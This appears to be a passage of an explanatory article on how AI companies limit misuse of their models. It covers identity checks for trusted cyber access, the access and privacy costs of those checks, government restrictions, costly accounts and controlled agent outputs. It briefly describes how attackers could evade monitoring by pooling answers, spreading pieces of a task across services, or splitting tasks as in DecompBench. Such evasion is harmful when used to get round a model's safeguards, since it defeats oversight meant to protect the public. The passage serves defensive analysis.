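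OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of the Daybreak program, works in a similar way. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes a government ID check and further identity checks like those banks use. Since September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. Members without such a passkey go back to standard access.

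Under these programs, honest professionals make their sensitive requests through stable accounts that the company recognises. The company can then refuse the same requests from strangers without stopping the professionals' work. If an account looks suspicious, the company also has a name to investigate.

However, verification doesn't reveal who shares answers. Several verified people can pool what they learn, and an employee with approved access can misuse it. OpenAI says it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse. One company's check also doesn't link a person's accounts at other companies, so an attacker could still get different pieces from different services. A company's monitor can compare a verified user's new requests with old ones only while retention rules let the company keep the old ones.

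### The price in access and privacy

People who can't pass a check lose access even if their work is honest. That may include students, hobbyists and researchers without an employer to vouch for them. OpenAI also requires some developers to verify their organisation before they can use certain models. Applicants can fail because their document is blurry or their selfie doesn't match its photograph. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override the result and that it can't give further details about a decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal.

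A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, gives one example. The poster, a security researcher at a large company, passed Anthropic's check at once but could not join OpenAI's program, even though its identity check had succeeded. The poster wrote that support staff had no way to escalate the problem. Such errors can keep an honest applicant out, though a single complaint can't show how common they are.

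Governments can narrow access much further. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration had approved. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them. These measures responded to cybersecurity risks in general, and OpenAI called its restriction temporary. By October, Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 as generally available. Still, a system that verifies identity can also exclude people by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether a particular person is an attacker.

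Identity checks reduce privacy for everyone who passes them. A company that knows a user's legal name can connect it to years of questions about health, work or politics. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as an alternative. Such a credential could, for example, prove that a person has only one account without revealing who the person is. This would help the monitor group requests by person more reliably, but it would also make it harder for the company to investigate or report a suspected attacker.

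### Costly accounts and controlled answers

A company can deter people from opening many accounts by charging a deposit or limiting what a new account can do, and neither measure requires it to learn much about the owners. OpenAI's organisation check requires ID and also limits how often each ID can be used. When OpenAI introduced the check, Business Standard reported that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A person with one ID would therefore need 360 days to verify five organisations, while someone who can recruit four other people could do it in a day.

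The food shop could answer allergy questions only for customers who have placed an order. The competitor would then have to buy five meals, which is a low price for a secret recipe. Honest customers could no longer find out whether the sauce was safe before paying.

Controlling the answers is most practical when an AI agent works inside systems that the company runs. The company can restrict the agent's tools, run its programs in an isolated environment and check the combined result before it takes effect. Such a check could have caught the split tasks in DecompBench. The user's identity would then matter less, because the pieces would be combined on the company's own systems.

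The company has no such control over an ordinary chatbot reply, since the user can copy the text and use it anywhere. The company could withhold the most sensitive details or provide them only inside a restricted tool. Honest users, including security staff who need to test a repair on their own systems, would then get less useful answers.
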